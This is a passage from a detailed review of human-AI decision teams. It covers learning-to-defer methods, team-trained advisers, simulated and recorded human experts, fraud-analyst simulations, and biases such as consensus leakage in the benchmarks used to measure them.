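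A higher error cost has the opposite effect. At β = 7, with a perfect human, the acceptance threshold is about 0.94. In the draft, the team with the accuracy-trained linear FICO model then did worse than the human alone, and the same happened with the neural network on MIMIC at β = 500. A model with accurate confidence can't make the team worse than the human alone, because the human accepts its recommendation only when doing so raises expected utility. These models must therefore have been overconfident on some of the cases where their confidence was close to 1. A retrained model that becomes uncertain helps the team here, although the team could get the same result by switching the model off. The error cost at which team training helped most varied by dataset.

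### Is expected utility still worth improving?

Bansal and colleagues argue that expected utility matters even though empirical utility fell. Their argument has some merit, because the assumed human chooses by comparing expected payoffs, so the model's probabilities are part of its contribution to the team. Empirical utility counts a wrong answer at 76% confidence and a wrong answer at 99% as equally bad, since the human accepts both. Expected utility penalises the second more, which is useful if people check confident advice less carefully. Bansal and colleagues warn that the accept-or-solve policy they studied can be dangerous in practice, because people may accept confident recommendations with little thought and the model may fail in unexpected ways.

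But this is a reason to use expected utility alongside empirical utility, and only a weak reason to prefer it when the two disagree. Staff at a bank that adopted the retrained FICO model would have to decide every application themselves. Bansal and colleagues call for tests with human subjects, and Mahmood, Lu and Yin later tested trained AI advisers with people in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*.

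### Later attempts to train on the team's actual decisions

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, avoid the problem with expected utility by counting actual mistakes. Their method, TeamRules, builds an adviser from short if-then rules. For each training case where the advice is wrong, the loss increases by the probability that the human would accept it. The loss also includes a penalty for each time the advice contradicts the human. Counting mistakes gives no smooth slope to follow, so TeamRules uses simulated annealing, a search that changes the rules at random, keeps improvements, and sometimes keeps a worse set early on to avoid getting stuck.

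They tested it with three kinds of simulated human. A rational one takes advice only on the cases where their own accuracy is low, a neutral one mostly does so, and an irrational one does the opposite. These are the shares of wrong final decisions on FICO when contradicting the human costs nothing:

| Simulated human | Human alone | With accuracy-trained rules | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
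| Rational | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

With the rational human, the closest to the one Bansal and colleagues assumed, team training made the result slightly worse. The human already filtered out the harmful advice, and TeamRules had to learn from limited data when to advise. Across all five datasets, TeamRules beat the accuracy-trained rules on two with the rational human and on all five with the neutral one.

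Much of that advantage comes from TeamRules' ability to withhold advice, whereas the accuracy-trained rules gave advice on every case. TeamRules gave the irrational human no advice, so its error rate equals the human's. A third method, which could also withhold advice and used data on the human's past decisions but not their response to advice, reached 21.5% with the neutral human on FICO, close to TeamRules' 21.1%. Wolczynski and colleagues didn't test accuracy-trained rules with a filter that suppresses unhelpful advice, so their comparison doesn't isolate the gain from training the rules for the team. In these tests, TeamRules was also given perfect information about which advice the human would accept.

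The same researchers tested a newer version in *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), again with simulated experts. They compared the value of the team's decisions, minus the cost of dealing with advice that contradicted the human, with the value of the human's decisions alone. Accuracy-trained advisers often made the team worse off than the human alone, even when they were more accurate than the human. In one heart-disease setting, an adviser with 78% accuracy made a human with 83% accuracy worse off even when contradictions had no cost. TeamRules added value or at least avoided the losses. But the accuracy-trained adviser again had to give advice on every case, so its losses reflect constant advice as well as its training.

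*Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021) trains a deferral team to maximise the reward from actual decisions. With decisions from real crowd workers, the team received a higher reward than the algorithm alone when human work was cheap. When human work was expensive, the system learned to leave every decision to the algorithm, so the gain disappeared.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, question whether a model can safely neglect the cases a human handles alone. Their simulated human ignores the model's advice when confident, but still notices when the model disagrees. When the human is not confident, the chance that they accept advice equals the rate at which the model agreed with them on the confident cases. A model that gives up accuracy on cases the human handles well may therefore lose the trust it needs on the cases the human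 handles poorly.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model directly on the team's loss, using photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds and a human simulated from real people's answers. The team was 70.9% accurate with this model and 69.1% accurate with a model trained for its own accuracy, although the team-trained model was about 5 points less accurate alone. The researchers stopped training when a model reached the human's accuracy of about 65%, to leave room for the human to contribute. The 1.8-point gain therefore applies to a deliberately weakened model, and the earlier argument about capacity suggests that a fully trained one would leave less room for improvement.

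They then trained two specialists, one to agree with the human and one to help where the human was unsure, and showed the human the advice of whichever was more confident. This raised team accuracy to 75.1%. But the specialists scored 82.6% without the human, so the team would have made fewer mistakes if the human had accepted every recommendation.

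## How large are the gains with simulated experts?

In Mozannar and Sontag's tests with simulated experts, joint training beat a confidence comparison by 1 to 2 percentage points on standard image datasets. The gain rose to 6 to 8 points when the model was very simple or had few training examples, and it almost disappeared on tweets. In later simulations, the experts made more human-like errors, but these studies mostly tested how to assign cases to people and didn't train the model for the team.

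### An expert who knows some classes and guesses the rest

The standard simulated expert is always right on the first k image classes and guesses at random on the others. Mozannar and Sontag used it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and horses. With k = 5, the expert is right on every image in five classes and, by chance, on 10% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 55%.

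This expert's errors are unusually easy to predict, because a deferral rule needs only the image's class. The network is already learning to identify the class, and every training label also shows whether the expert can classify that kind of image.

The network in this test was wrong on about 9.5% of images by itself. If its errors fall evenly across the ten classes, a rough calculation gives a gain of 5.2 points for perfect routing with the k = 5 expert and 4.8 points for a rule based only on each image's class. In the earlier invented example of shared difficulty, perfect routing would have gained 5.3 points, but the best achievable rule gained nothing.

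### How the training loss uses the expert's strengths

Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with one output for each class and an extra one for "defer". The system follows whichever output is highest. For each training image, the loss is

loss = −w · log p(right class) − e · log p(defer)

Here p is the probability the network gives to an output, and e is 1 if the expert got the image right and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 when the expert is wrong and α when the expert is right. Training therefore pushes the network towards the right class, and also towards deferring if the expert got the image right. For those images, a small α weakens the push towards the right class.

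Minimising the loss at α = 1 is theoretically guaranteed to produce the best possible team, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Other values of α lack that guarantee but can work better when the network is limited.

Mozannar and Sontag used an artificial task to show why. They generated 200 random datasets, each with two groups of points described by ten numbers. The expert classified one group as well as possible, and the model could only draw a flat boundary. Joint training with α = 0 beat the confidence comparison by 6.39 points on average, with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. It did as well as a system that was given each point's group and trained only on the group the expert couldn't handle.

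With α = 0.5 or α = 1, joint training only matched the confidence comparison, because training still fit the model to both groups. The 6.39-point gain comes from the best of three settings. It supports the earlier argument that a model with little capacity benefits from ignoring the expert's cases, but training the model and the rule together wasn't enough to produce it.

### Smaller gains on photographs

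On CIFAR-10, the average lead over the confidence comparison was 1.01 points. The network alone scored 90.47%. The table gives accuracy for some of the experts.

| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone | Confidence comparison | Joint training, α = 0.5 | Joint training, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 90.56% | 91.01% | 91.00% |
| 5 | 55% | 92.52% | 93.66% | 93.40% |
| 6 | 64% | 94.15% | 96.03% | 95.06% |
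| 8 | 82% | 97.35% | 98.25% | 97.30% |
| 9 | 91% | 98.05% | 99.00% | 97.70% |

The lead of about 1 point was measured with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the version that has the guarantee, the lead averaged only about 0.45 points over all ten experts, and the confidence comparison did slightly better for the experts who knew eight or nine classes.

Routing accounts for most of the team's improvement. With the expert who knew eight classes, adding the expert and a confidence comparison raised accuracy by 6.9 points over the network alone. Joint training with α = 0.5 added another 0.9 points. That further gain may not come entirely from a better-adapted classifier, because the two systems also learned their deferral rules differently.

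The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Mozannar and Sontag tested their own version of the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues, and it almost never deferred to experts who knew up to seven classes. The network had memorised the training images, so its training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, which made keeping every case look better than deferring. Against that system, joint training with α = 0.5 would have led by 6.7 points with the expert who knew seven classes, instead of 1.6.

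### A deliberately weakened network

The same type of network could reach 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with careful tuning and data augmentation (also training on altered copies of the images). Mozannar and Sontag used a smaller network without augmentation. They said they wanted to show the merit of their approach for a given fixed model, not reach the highest accuracy.

That is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it makes the gains larger than a developer with a well-tuned network should expect. A network that scores 96.2% makes 3.8 errors per hundred images instead of 9.5. In the rough calculation for the expert who knows five classes, the maximum gain from perfect routing would fall from 5.2 points to about 2.1.

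Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, went further and used a very small network that scored 76.3% on CIFAR-10. They noted that a strong network would be nearly perfect on datasets like this one, so deferring to experts could improve accuracy very little. Their experts labelled a chosen set of classes perfectly and were always wrong on the rest.

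Ramgolam and colleagues also varied the expert's strength. One of their systems, which adapts to the individual expert, scored 0.9 points below the network alone when the expert knew two of the ten classes, 4.4 points above it when the expert knew five, and 12.9 points above it when the expert knew eight. They used the eight-class expert in the main experiments, explaining that a system would rarely defer to a much weaker expert and that a nearly perfect one would make the classifier redundant.

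This choice gives the expert and the network similar accuracy, which is when teamwork can help most. The 12.9-point gain is also relative to the network alone. The experts alone were right on about 82% of images, so the team outperformed them, its better member, by about 7 points. Neither figure isolates the effect of training the classifier for the team.

### When the team-trained system also defers more

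CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes. The network alone, this time trained with data augmentation, scored 79.28% on it. Mozannar and Sontag gave the expert 94% accuracy on the classes it knew, about as good as the best image classifiers of the time. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 classes, joint training beat the confidence comparison by an average of 1.60 points. When the expert knew fewer or more classes, the two methods performed about equally.

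But the jointly trained system also used the expert more. With the expert who knew 70 classes, it was 2.4 points more accurate than the confidence comparison, but it deferred 38% of images, almost twice the confidence comparison's 20%. The loss in these tests didn't penalise either system for using human time, so the results don't show which would do better with the same amount of help.

The largest gain on photographs came when Mozannar and Sontag cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 2,000. With the five-class expert, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for the confidence comparison. They argue that joint training makes better use of scarce data because it fits one network instead of two.

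With 2,000 images, though, the jointly trained system deferred 64% of cases, while the confidence comparison deferred only 27%. The published figures imply that the expert was right on roughly 70% of the deferred images in both systems. The jointly trained system was more accurate on the images it kept (71.5% against 59%), partly because it kept only about half as many. A hospital with few training examples might welcome a system that defers this often, but it would need enough staff to review the deferred cases.

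With all 50,000 images, both systems deferred about 28% of cases, and joint training's lead at α = 1 shrank to 0.9 points.

### Tweets and chest X-rays

Mozannar and Sontag also tried a task where the expert's errors depended on something other than the class. They used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. An existing language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English, and they set the simulated experts' accuracy based on that estimate. Of the three experts, one was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, and the other two were each less accurate on one kind.

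| Simulated expert | Expert alone | Confidence comparison | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both | 89.76% | 93.22% | 93.36% | +0.14 |
| Worse on African-American English | 84.28% | 92.42% | 92.91% | +0.49 |
| Worse on other tweets | 80.40% | 90.60% | 90.42% | −0.18 |

The classifier alone scored 88.26%, so both teams did clearly better than either member. Joint training made almost no difference to accuracy. A classifier trained for accuracy did slightly better than both teams when its deferral rule used the expert's error rates and each tweet's dialect. This suggests that the small remaining gains would come from a better deferral rule.

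The two systems differed more in their bias between dialects. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English and in other English. With the expert who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap between the two rates was 45 percentage points for the confidence comparison and 29 for joint training, both larger than the 23-point gap for the classifier alone. With the expert who was less accurate on tweets in other English, the confidence comparison had the smaller gap, 15 points compared with 23 for joint training.

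Their test on chest X-rays compared systems at the same coverage so that each required the same amount of human work. The task was to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The simulated expert was designed to be more accurate when the image showed a support device, because such a patient may have a medical history known to the expert. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

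When the expert was right 70% of the time on every image, joint training's best score was 0.003 to 0.010 higher than the confidence comparison's, depending on the condition. When the expert was right on 70% of images without a device and all images with one, the lead was 0.019 to 0.042, or 0.007 to 0.027 when averaged over all levels of coverage. Joint training can gain more when the contrast between the expert's strengths and weaknesses is larger, and the experimenter sets that contrast.

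### Simulated fraud analysts

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2023) argue that class-based experts depend on a single feature or concept, so they don't test whether a method can learn varied kinds of expertise. They built a dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts who review applications to open a bank account. The one million applications are also synthetic, generated from anonymised real ones.

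Each analyst has a separate probability for each of the two possible mistakes:

- P(decline a legitimate application) = σ(b₀ − c·s)
- P(accept a fraudulent application) = σ(b₁ + c·s)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score s is a weighted sum of the application's features and a fraud model's score, with different weights for each analyst. A higher s makes the analyst more lenient. The numbers b₀ and b₁ set the basic error rates, and c sets how strongly the errors depend on the case. A random draw determines whether the analyst makes the mistake, so the same analyst can treat two similar applications differently.

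The standard analysts each depend on about twelve features. Of the three other groups, one is more likely to reject older customers, one follows the model's score closely, and one depends on fewer features.

FiFAR also limits how many applications the analysts can review. It divides the applications into batches of 250 or 5,000 and allows the system to defer 20% or 50% of each batch to the analysts. In some scenarios half the analysts are absent from each batch, and in some their individual capacities differ. Combining these settings with different groups of analysts and random draws gave 300 scenarios.

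Alves and colleagues trained a fraud model and then kept it fixed. The simplest rule automatically declined the riskiest 5% of applications, sent the next riskiest to analysts at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. Two other rules used past decisions to predict each analyst's mistakes, in order to match each case with a suitable analyst. The loss weighted a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as a wrongly declined customer.

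When the pool included every kind of analyst, the model alone had a loss of 918. Sending cases to random analysts cut the loss to between 746 and 768, depending on capacity and absences. The rules that predicted each analyst's mistakes did worse than random assignment in every such setting, with losses of 765 to 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well.

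The result changed when the pool contained only one kind of analyst. These are the losses with batches of 250 and 50% deferral, where the second rule chose the assignments for a whole batch at once:

| Analysts in the pool | Random analyst | Analyst chosen from predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 739 | 782 |
| Follow the model's score | 815 | 783 |
| Depend on few features | 752 | 737 |
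| Harsher on older customers | 722 | 687 |

Predicting individual mistakes helped with the last three groups. Alves and colleagues think these groups were easier to model because one feature dominated their errors or they relied on few features. Class-based experts are simpler still, so success with them is weak evidence that a method could learn the errors of a more complicated person.

FiFAR doesn't measure the gain from team training, since the fraud model never changed. It also left out established deferral methods because none could handle limits on each analyst's capacity. Feedzai (2025), the company behind the dataset, has since released OpenL2D, free software for generating simulated experts. Alves and colleagues recommend using real human decisions, where available, rather than synthetic ones.

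### Better assignment with the same model

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a more successful method for the same kind of fraud task. DeCCaF fits one model of the whole team's mistakes, so it can learn from patterns that analysts share. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimise the expected losses from errors without exceeding anyone's capacity.

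They tested it with teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three costs for a wrongly declined customer. Each scenario had 25 variations. In five of them, each analyst and the classifier received a tenth of the alerts, and in the other 20 their shares varied around that level. In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the middle cost, the average costs per 100 alerts were:

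| How the alerts were handled | Cost |
|---|---|
| Decline every application | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Separate model of each analyst | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

DeCCaF lowered costs by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the method with separate analyst models in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, the comparison was inconclusive, and DeCCaF was also no better than random assignment. Predicting who would be right was difficult even with simulated people. In the two scenarios where wrongly declining a customer cost least, the predictions distinguished the analysts' right decisions from their wrong ones no better than chance.

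Both methods used the same classifier, so the 8.4% gain came from better assignment. Alves and colleagues trained the classifier separately, partly because a team-trained classifier would be weakest on the cases it usually defers, and would have to decide those cases whenever analysts were unavailable.

### What the simulations leave out

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the obstacles to moving from these experiments to a working fraud department at an online shop, where a model handles thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps the most difficult 5%.

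The first obstacle is missing human answers. A simulated expert can label every training case for free, but the analysts have labelled only the cases sent to them, which are unusually hard. A model that fills in the missing answers from the existing ones may therefore be wrong about how the analysts would handle ordinary purchases. Methods for several experts often need every expert to label every case, which would use up the time the shop hired the analysts for.

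Staff availability is another problem. A rule that considers one case at a time could send every case to the best analyst. FiFAR and DeCCaF prevent this with capacity limits. But simulations of joint training usually assume that the expert is always available, so they leave out the harm done when nobody can take the deferred cases. Leitão and colleagues add that a team-trained model would be a poor adviser on the cases that reach the analysts.

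The true answer may be missing too. If the shop declines a purchase, it never learns whether the purchase was fraudulent. A simulation built on a fully labelled dataset avoids this problem, because it can mark every decision as right or wrong.

Finally, fraudsters adapt to the system, and analysts learn, tire and revise their beliefs. Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that deferral works poorly when the data shift over time, and that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty. *FiFAR*'s simulated analysts make different errors on different cases, but their chance of error on a given case doesn't depend on how many others they have just reviewed or how difficult those were.

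Workload can greatly affect how well experts perform. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating experts as "static oracles". It makes the simulated expert's accuracy fall as work accumulates, and checks this pattern against real human behaviour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about experts who change over time.

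### Tests of methods for scarce human labels

Several recent methods are designed to need fewer human answers, and some of their tests use real people's labels. Nguyen and colleagues developed a method that alternates between estimating the missing answers and updating the system with those estimates. They tested it with two simulated experts on CIFAR-100 and with recorded labels from real annotators on chest X-rays, colon tissue (the Chaoyang dataset) and mouse bone (the MiceBone dataset). They then deleted some of the human labels at random.

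Each score below is the team's accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. "Best rival" is the best of three other methods for handling missing labels. With all labels present, the four methods are identical.

| Dataset and experts | No labels deleted | 30% deleted: best rival | 30% deleted: new method | 70% deleted: best rival | 70% deleted: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated | 75.4 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
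| Chaoyang, two real | 89.5 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, eight real | 79.6 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The new method was ahead with both simulated and real experts. Deleting labels lowered the score with simulated experts, but on MiceBone, which has real annotators, every score in the table was higher with labels missing than with all of them present. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With all the labels, the system learned to rely more on an annotator who was the most accurate on the training images but less accurate on the test images.

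Forcing the system to share work evenly improved the MiceBone results. On Chaoyang, the unrestricted system sent 46% of all images to the most accurate of the three annotators. Sharing the human work evenly there lowered team accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.4%.

These experiments still avoid the problem Leitão and colleagues describe, because random deletion leaves a representative sample of each person's work. They also don't estimate the gain from team training, because the classifier learns from the true answer on every case and the rival systems are other deferral methods that handle missing labels differently.

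A related problem is how to defer to someone who wasn't in the training data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes two earlier methods, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, that infer a new expert's strengths from a small set of that person's answers. Ramgolam and colleagues built on L2D-Pop, using a few answers from each expert to generate artificial labels for the rest of the training data. With 100 answers per expert, their best system reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10, close to its result with complete labels. Results were similar on pictures of clothing and traffic signs.

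Ramgolam and colleagues simulated all their experts, including the five the system hadn't seen before. They acknowledge that the method needs a clean initial set of answers, in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on any given type of image. Their class-based experts meet this condition by design, but a person who recognises most cats and misses a few does not.

Two papers from 2026 use CIFAR-10H, a collection of crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* uses it to test whether the training problems found with synthetic experts also appear with real people's labels, which are correlated and noisy. The method that was stable with synthetic experts was also stable with these labels, though the experiment used only one training run per method and kept most of the network frozen.

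*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) combined the real labels into three "experts" and added artificial noise so that each was knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. The baseline used the classifier's label when the classifier was at least 50% confident and otherwise chose an expert at random. The new method chose more suitable experts than this baseline, but the added noise had again tied each expert's strengths to visible classes.

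## What do benchmarks with real human labels measure?

Benchmarks with recorded human labels use people's real errors instead of those of a simulated expert. Researchers still have to choose who counts as the expert and which answer counts as correct, and both choices affect the measured gain. Six datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Cases | Who labelled them | Correct answer | The "expert" |
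|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs in 10 categories | 2,571 online workers, about 51 per image | Original CIFAR-10 label | A worker who had no part in the answer |
| ImageNet-16H | 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each at four levels of distortion | 145 online participants, about 6 per image | Original ImageNet label | A participant who had no part in the answer |
| COMPAS | About 1,000 defendants | People who predicted reoffending | Whether the defendant reoffended | A person who had no part in the answer |
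| Hate Speech | About 25,000 tweets in 3 categories | 3 annotators per tweet | Majority vote | One of the same 3 annotators |
| Galaxy Zoo | 10,000 images of galaxies, smooth or not smooth | 30 volunteers per image | Majority vote | One of the same 30 volunteers |
| NIH chest X-rays | About 4,400 X-rays, checked for 4 conditions | Several radiologists per X-ray | The radiologists' consensus | One of the same radiologists |

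To collect the CIFAR-10H labels for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) paid each worker $1.50 to sort 200 images, 20 from each category. They asked workers to be both quick and accurate. Workers took 15 minutes on average, or at most 4.5 seconds per image. Every 20 images, an obvious one served as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.

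*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) compared one randomly drawn human label per image with the original label. The human labels were wrong for 4.6% of the CIFAR-10H images and, in one test, for 10% of the ImageNet-16H images.

Both error rates partly reflect how the experimenters set up the task. Peterson and colleagues chose tiny, blurry pictures partly because people make too few mistakes on sharp ones. Steyvers and colleagues distorted the ImageNet photographs by varying amounts so that human and machine accuracy would vary. COMPAS is hard even without such changes. In tests by Mozannar and colleagues, no deferral method brought the team's accuracy above about 68%.

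### When the expert's vote counts towards the answer

In the last three datasets of the table, the expert is one of the people whose votes decided the correct answer. This causes consensus leakage, which makes the expert look more accurate than they are.

Suppose three people label a tweet that really is hate speech. Two call it offensive and the third calls it hate speech, so "offensive" becomes the correct answer by majority vote. A model that answers "hate speech" is then marked wrong. If the researchers pick one of the three people at random as the expert, there is a two-in-three chance that the expert's wrong answer is marked right.

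The size of the effect is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions, if the three annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors. Take annotators who are each right 80% of the time:

1. All three agree on 52% of cases (51.2% where all are right and 0.8% where all are wrong). Whoever the researchers pick then matches the majority.
2. On the other 48%, two of the three match the majority, so a random pick matches it two times in three.
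3. The expert's apparent accuracy is 52% + ⅔ × 48% = 84%.

A fourth person who is also right 80% of the time, but didn't vote, would match the majority on only 74% of cases, because the majority is wrong on about 10%. The model didn't vote either, so if errors are independent, it would appear to be 10 points worse than an equally accurate human who did vote.

| True accuracy of each person | Apparent accuracy of one of the three voters | Apparent accuracy of an equally good outsider |
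|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 60% | 76% | 53% |
| 50% (guessing) | 75% | 50% |

With 30 voters, as in Galaxy Zoo, the problem is much smaller. People who guessed would appear to be right about 57% of the time, and people who were right 80% of the time would score almost exactly 80%.

Leakage is worst on hard cases, which are the ones a deferral rule tends to pass to the human. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more accurate the human was than the model on the deferred cases alone. When the best system for Hate Speech deferred a tenth of the tweets, the human's lead on those tweets was 29.5 points. If each annotator was really right on about 60% of them, leakage alone could produce a lead of about 23 points over an equally good model, though this is only a rough guide because the tweets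 have three possible labels. But some of the lead could well be real. On CIFAR-10H, where the workers' labels weren't used to set the correct answer, the human's lead on the deferred tenth was 26.5 points.

Leakage inflates the scores of every team whose model defers to the human, so its effect partly cancels out when researchers compare a team-trained model with an accuracy-trained one. The comparison is still biased towards whichever system defers more. It may also be biased towards the team-trained model, which can neglect hard cases that the human only appears to handle well.

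The remedy is to leave the chosen expert out of the vote. Mozannar and colleagues give an example in which three or more radiologists settle the diagnosis and the expert is another radiologist "not involved with the label". But their own X-ray benchmark draws the expert from the group that produced the consensus. Leaving one person out is easy with 30 volunteers, but with three annotators it leaves only two, who may disagree.

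A separate answer key can have the opposite bias, favoring the model. A model trained on CIFAR-10 learns from labels made the same way as those used to score it, so it can pick up any odd conventions about borderline images. The workers never saw those labels, so they may be marked wrong for reasonable answers.

### An average person who doesn't exist

Each CIFAR-10H worker labelled only 2% of the images, so to get a human answer for all 10,000, researchers usually draw one label per image from everyone who labelled it. The resulting "expert" combines answers from more than 2,500 people, about four from each. With ImageNet-16H, the same method takes about eight answers from each participant at a given level of distortion. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), for example, samples its unaided human labels for ImageNet-16H from the pooled answers.

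The patchwork can hide the differences that make deferral worthwhile. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of scan and a model that is right on 90% of each. Dr A is right on every scan of the first kind and 70% of the second, while Dr B is right on 70% of the first and every scan of the second.

- If a benchmark picks one of the two doctors at random for each scan, the "expert" is right on 85% of both kinds. The best rule never defers, and the team scores 90%.
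- If Dr A is the only expert, the rule sends her the first kind of scan and the team scores 95%.
- If the rule can choose between the two doctors, the team makes no errors.

The benchmark would show no gain from deferral, even though either doctor would improve the team. It would also give a team-trained model nothing to adapt to, whereas a model trained with Dr A could concentrate on the second kind of scan.

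Averaging across people preserves only the difficulties that most of them share, such as a blurry cat that looks like a dog. Kerrigan and colleagues represent the human with a single table of how often people give each answer for each true category. Steyvers and colleagues also fit one set of human parameters for everyone because they had few answers from any one person, though they note that their method could allow for individual differences.

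Keeping track of who gave which answer wouldn't solve the problem in these datasets. A CIFAR-10H worker saw 20 images per category. If she got 18 of the 20 cats right, her true accuracy on cats could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. That range is far too wide for a deferral rule that has to compare her with a model.

Average human accuracy is a sensible model of the expert for some jobs. If a social media company sends each deferred post to whichever of its thousand moderators is free, the relevant measure is the average moderator's accuracy. An average is a poor model for a clinic with two radiologists.

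### Why a replayed answer isn't a live decision

The people who labelled these datasets didn't know that a model would later select some of their cases. They also saw a different mix of cases from the one a deferral system would give them. CIFAR-10H workers saw equal numbers of cats, ships and so on. Deferral can change the mix considerably. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three common deferral methods on the chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the systems deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with pneumothorax. A radiologist receiving the deferred X-rays would therefore see the condition roughly four or five times as often as in the full set.

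The researchers then tested people on deferred galaxy images. Participants became less accurate on the more common galaxy type when it heavily outnumbered the other, an effect that recorded labels can't reproduce.

Incentives and time also differ between labeling and working in a team. A worker who spends four seconds on a picture for less than a cent has little reason to check it again, while a doctor who knows that the software was unsure about a scan may examine it much more carefully. Recorded labels could therefore understate how well people would perform in a working team, though fatigue could have the opposite effect.

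The image benchmarks, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, also leave out any information that only the human has. People see the same picture as the model and nothing else about the case, so gains can come only from the model's failure to make full use of the picture.

Recorded labels have an advantage over data from a working system because they include a human answer for every case, so researchers can check what the human would have said about cases the model kept. A hospital that uses deferral has no human answers for those cases. For such systems, Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy just on either side of the deferral cutoff, where the model and the human handle very similar cases. Any jump in accuracy at the cutoff then estimates the effect of deferring. But they warn that this fails if experts make a special effort on deferred cases, since the jump would then include the effect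 of that effort.

### What newer datasets add

To test whether a model can adapt to a particular person, researchers need identified experts who each judge hundreds of cases. Even studies of how to choose among people often lack such data. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) tests a method for selecting a group of people to consult on ImageNet-16H, which has about six human answers per image.

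*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) uses BrainBench alongside ImageNet-16H. BrainBench improves on the older datasets because its participants were 171 neuroscience experts and the correct answers didn't depend on their votes. In each test case, an expert read two versions of a research abstract, one with the study's real results and one with altered results, and picked the one they thought was real. But each expert judged only three of the 100 test cases. After exclusions, that left 503 judgments, too few to show what any one expert was good at.

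*Should I stay or should I show?* combines the original unaided answers to the ImageNet-16H pictures with answers from people who had help from a model, taken from a 2024 study by De Toni and colleagues. With both sets, researchers can estimate how a model's help changes people's errors, which they can't do from the unaided answers alone. But the aided answers reflect the particular help those participants received, so they may not predict how people would respond to a retrained model.

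The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues comes closer to following individuals on deferred cases. Its 226 participants each classified 150 deferred images, enough to compare people and see how the mix of cases affects them. However, the researchers chose a task that needs no expertise and removed images on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers agreed. The hardest images, where individual skill might matter most, are therefore missing.

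The medical datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used do distinguish between annotators. But as their mouse-bone results showed, an annotator's accuracy can differ between the training and test images, so a dataset that tracks individual annotators needs enough cases to show whether their strengths hold on new images.

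## When does joint training beat training in stages?

Joint training has clearly beaten staged training when the model was too simple for its task, but the gains have usually been small with more capable models. Much of the evidence comes from Wilder and colleagues, who trained the same kinds of network both ways using recorded answers from volunteers and pathologists. Later work found that some joint losses damage the classifier, and that the choice of loss can matter more than whether training is joint or staged.

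### Two systems that decide when to ask

In the first system that Wilder and colleagues built, the human's answer is final whenever the system asks for it. The joint version uses the blended loss described earlier, with weight q on the human's answer and 1 − q on the model's. If the human is right about a galaxy and q is 0.9, raising the model's probability for the right answer from 20% to 80% raises the blended probability only from 92% to 98%. If q is 0.1, the same improvement raises it from 28% to 82%. Joint training therefore gains little from improving the model on cases the human will take and get right. If the human is wrong, all of the blend's probability for the right answer comes from the model, so the model still needs to learn those cases.

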